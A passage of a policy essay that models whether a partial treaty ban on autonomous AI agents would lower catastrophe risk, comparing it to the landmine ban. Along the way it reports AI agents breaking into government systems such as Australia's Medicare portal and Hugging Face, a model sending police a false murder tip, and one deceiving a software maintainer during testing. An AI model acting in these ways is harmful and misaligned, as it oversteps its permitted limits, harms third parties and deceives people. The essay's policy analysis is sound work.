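| No ban, but all become safer | 12 | 1.5% | 16.6% |
| No ban, very dangerous agents | 12 | 30% | 98.6% |
| Ban removes two, very dangerous agents | 10 | 30% | 97.2% |

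Removing two of the 12 developers cuts the yearly risk by about 3 percentage points. If stigma or pressure on supplies also made the other ten safer, the risk would fall by a further 4 points. Making all 12 safer without a ban would reduce the risk more than removing two, provided it cut each developer's chance of disaster by more than about a sixth.

A partial ban that removes two of twelve developers lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by q<sup>10</sup> − q<sup>12</sup>, where q is each developer's chance of a year without causing one. This reduction is at most 6.7 percentage points, when each developer has about a 9 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If each has a 30 percent chance, removing two hardly matters, because the remaining ten are almost certain to cause one. So a ban this limited cannot make the world safe, whatever one believes about the danger of agents.

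A partial ban could still delay a catastrophe. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the average wait for one would be 4.6 years at 21.5 percent and 7.1 years at 14.0 percent. The extra two and a half years would be valuable if researchers used them to find ways of controlling agents.

The calculation assumes that developers fail independently, which is doubtful. Associated Press reports that one security start-up, Irregular, was running the tests in several of the 2026 cases. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so they may share undiscovered flaws. Suppose each of the 12 has a 1 percent chance of failing independently, plus a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail. Removing two developers then cuts the chance of at least one failure only from 12.2 to 10.5 percent. But fixing a shared flaw would help every developer, inside and outside the treaty.

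The reduction also depends on which developers the ban removes, because some are riskier than others. If the ban removes two careful developers with a 0.5 percent chance each and leaves ten with 2.3 percent each, the total risk falls only from 21.5 to 20.8 percent. If it instead removes two reckless developers with a 7 percent chance each and leaves ten with 1 percent each, the total falls from 21.8 to 9.6 percent. A treaty among willing states is more likely to remove the careful developers, because governments that worry about agents probably already supervise their developers more closely.

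The two developers might also move. Barrett describes a similar effect in pollution control, called trade leakage, in which dirty industries shrink in countries with the rules and grow in countries without them. If both developers relocated to California and carried on as before, the risk would stay at 21.5 percent. If they closed and their best researchers joined the remaining ten developers, the extra talent might speed up the work there and raise each developer's risk from 2 to 2.4 percent. The total would then be 21.6 percent, no lower than without the ban.

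Even two out of 12 is a generous assumption, because *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only jurisdictions where companies develop the most advanced models.

### Would a ban make outsiders more careful?

More than half of the drop from 21.5 to 14.0 percent comes from developers the ban would not cover. The ban could affect them in the same five ways that the weapons bans could affect countries that did not join, starting with stigma.

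Stigma requires a visible harm and someone to blame for it. Experts could identify the mines near Shiraz from photographs. Hugging Face detected its intruder and suspected an AI agent, but learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible. The Australian government didn't notice the Medicare breach. The agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It emailed the warning to a general address that officials check once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

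Outside investigators have had some success, but they can't always tell whose agent was responsible. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Victims therefore often depend on developers to admit responsibility, which a very harsh stigma could discourage.

But stigma has an advantage with agents that it lacked with mines, because no developer wants its agent to break into a health service, while an army does want its mines to explode. Public anger and the company's own interests therefore both favor preventing break-ins. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company should have handled the Medicare case better. He said it now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state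 of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken 30 days to report what it knew about the Medicare case.

That is a real improvement, and the incident, a prime minister's complaint and a parliamentary hearing were enough to bring it about without a ban. A treaty might make such pressure more consistent, but it would add to pressure that already exists.

### Copied models and the limits of a supply ban

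Pressure on supplies would do less. Developers could soon replace anything that members withheld except chips, and trained models are even harder to control. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal those of other developers.

Copying a model is the counterpart of making an improvised mine, but easier. Armed groups make mines slowly by hand, with varying results, while copying a model takes hours at most and produces an identical one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so an agent that members ban today could have a free equivalent within about a year.

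Every group that turns a downloaded model into an autonomous agent is also another possible source of catastrophe. Adding 500 such groups to the example, each with a 0.02 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, raises the total yearly risk from 21.5 to 29.0 percent.

Computing power limits how many copies of an agent can run, much as slow manual work limits how many improvised mines can be made. A person with one copy and a few chips can run only a few agents. Running hundreds of thousands would take a large data centre, which is hard to hide and expensive to equip. Controls on copying should therefore focus on large collections of chips, but the United States and China have most of those.

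### Investors, allies and voters

Investors in member states are unlikely to slow American developers, which can raise money at home. Customers may have more influence, as they did with Textron. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research goals, cites polling and research indicating that safety worries have become a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI, especially agents. But a business mainly worries about what an agent might do to its own systems, and has less reason to care whether a developer's next model attacks a third party during a test.

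Allies can cause friction, as Australia has. On 10 November, Albanese accepted every recommendation from a review into the Medicare case. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he plans to make companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can impose large penalties and test models independently. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a reporting law, since they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

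Australia did not propose a ban, even though an agent had just broken into one of its government's websites. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the country could not run away from the technology and had to engage with the leading companies. This suggests that even a fairly serious incident would not persuade many American allies to join the treaty. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed even a non-binding pledge on military AI. Some held back because of uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

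In the United States, public pressure is more promising for agents than it was for mines, because American agents can harm Americans, while American mines have mostly endangered people in other countries. Transluce says agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried to hack a US Education Department website, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Finke considers public support for limits on AI development plausible in the United States and Britain, though data from most countries are sparse. American voters could demand such limits without a foreign treaty, but campaigners could use one to show that limits are possible. People in China have no comparable way to put pressure on their government.

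On this evidence, a partial ban would probably reduce the total risk from rogue agents by about 5 percent. Members account for perhaps 5 percent of that risk, and relocation would undo about half of the reduction the ban achieved there. Stigma and friction with allies might cut the risk from everyone else by 3 percent or so, beyond whatever companies would do in response to the incidents themselves. In the example, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall from 21.5 to about 20.4 percent. These inputs are guesses. The reduction could be zero if the ban mostly moved researchers to California, or as much as 15 percent if the treaty helped to bring about a deal between Washington and Beijing.

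### Arguments for a partial ban

A reduction of 5 percent could still be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough. Members would also have fewer dangerous agents on their own territory, including in their research laboratories. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to deceive a real software maintainer outside the test. A ban covering research would have prevented that accident, but the accident did little damage, and Britain would have lost something more valuable by not learning about this behavior.

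A stronger argument is that the treaty could help members defend themselves together. Barrett expected that if countries could not rely on others to prevent a biological attack, they would spend more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Members could defend against rogue agents by watching each other's networks for intruders, sharing the details of attacks and agreeing in advance who may shut down a data centre in an emergency.

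Incident reporting would be a large part of this. Barrett recalls that China hid the SARS outbreak, which let the disease spread abroad. China had no legal duty to report it because the international health rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting agents that misbehave.

Countries can share warnings without banning anything, as Australia's plans show. Reporting also works only if the right companies take part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the effectiveness of international coordination depends on whether it covers "the actors and activities relevant to the hazard". A group of countries with almost none of the leading developers could exchange information about attacks on themselves, but would learn little about dangerous behaviour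 inside American and Chinese laboratories.

American companies might report more willingly to governments that regulate them than to governments that have banned their products. Australia intends to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. A government that treats the agent itself as illegal would find it harder to make that offer.

Supporters can also argue that a treaty would be ready for use after a disaster. Opinion might change within days, but negotiators would need months to agree on which agents to ban and how to check compliance. The Ottawa process benefited from an Austrian draft that existed before governments had committed to a ban. An AI treaty already in force would also have tested definitions and a staff with some experience of which rules companies evade.

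Members could use the time before a disaster to decide when a banned agent is safe enough to allow. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with a rule for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends limiting AI for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The organisation could do this without the United States or China as members, although it would need access to American and Chinese models to test its conclusions.

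The United States and China are less certain to adopt the members' text. MIRI's draft already offers them detailed rules, and Scher and colleagues would make them the first members of the council that governs the agreement. After a disaster, both governments might prefer something they controlled to a treaty that others had written. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that they would use a substantial part of an existing partial ban. That chance is still the best argument for a partial ban, because a treaty that both countries joined could remove far more risk than the partial ban itself.

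### Arguments against a partial ban

The main drawback for members would be weaker defences. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to fight them off. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said afterwards that defenders need access to nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes". Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers had once taken about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness, and that AI had cut this to around 10 hours.

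The treaty described here would leave members some protection, because it allows agents that handle tasks of up to a working day. It could also exempt cyber-defence and safety testing, much as the Ottawa Convention lets members keep mines for training deminers. Nearly every country needs at most a few thousand mines for that training, but any hospital, bank or ministry might want an autonomous agent for cyber-defence. If the exemption covered them all, a large share of the banned agents would become legal. Limiting it to a few government laboratories would preserve the ban but leave most organisations with weaker tools than their attackers.

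Members would also lose influence over how companies build agents. A regulator that buys, tests and licenses agents can insist on changes, but American developers have less reason to answer questions from a country that has banned their agents. Supporters can reply that Norway's wealth fund kept some influence over arms manufacturers by publishing why it refused to invest in them. But Norway could base those decisions on weapons that anyone could photograph, and a government without access to the laboratories would know much less about an unreleased model.

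MIRI also warns that under partial adoption, the most careful developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. Its solution is a coalition that includes both powers, which a partial ban would not have. The problem is limited for now because the member countries have few leading developers, but it would grow if the treaty attracted a country with several.

Firms in member states would also lobby against the ban as foreign competitors took their business. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma" for governments, which want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept any. Finland and Poland faced much the same choice over landmines and left the mine ban when they came to expect a war.

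An AI ban could lose members even faster. Finke assumes that most of the leading AI powers have joined an agreement, and that a non-member catching up with them could justify leaving it. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. In a ban without the United States and China, non-members would be ahead from the first day, so the situation Finke treats as an emergency would be permanent. A member that left could buy American agents as soon as its notice expired.

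A ban could also reassure governments too much. Ministers who have outlawed dangerous agents may find it harder to justify spending on protection against foreign ones. Australia is investigating why its systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and a law against running such agents in Australia would not have helped those systems detect it.

The mine ban offers a partial answer, since members of the Ottawa Convention also paid to clear mines. But an undetected agent, unlike mined land, gives no visible reminder that the danger remains. A treaty on agents could compensate by requiring members to monitor important networks, practise for emergencies and publish every serious incident. Those duties would probably protect members more than the ban would, and countries that want to keep using agents could accept them too.
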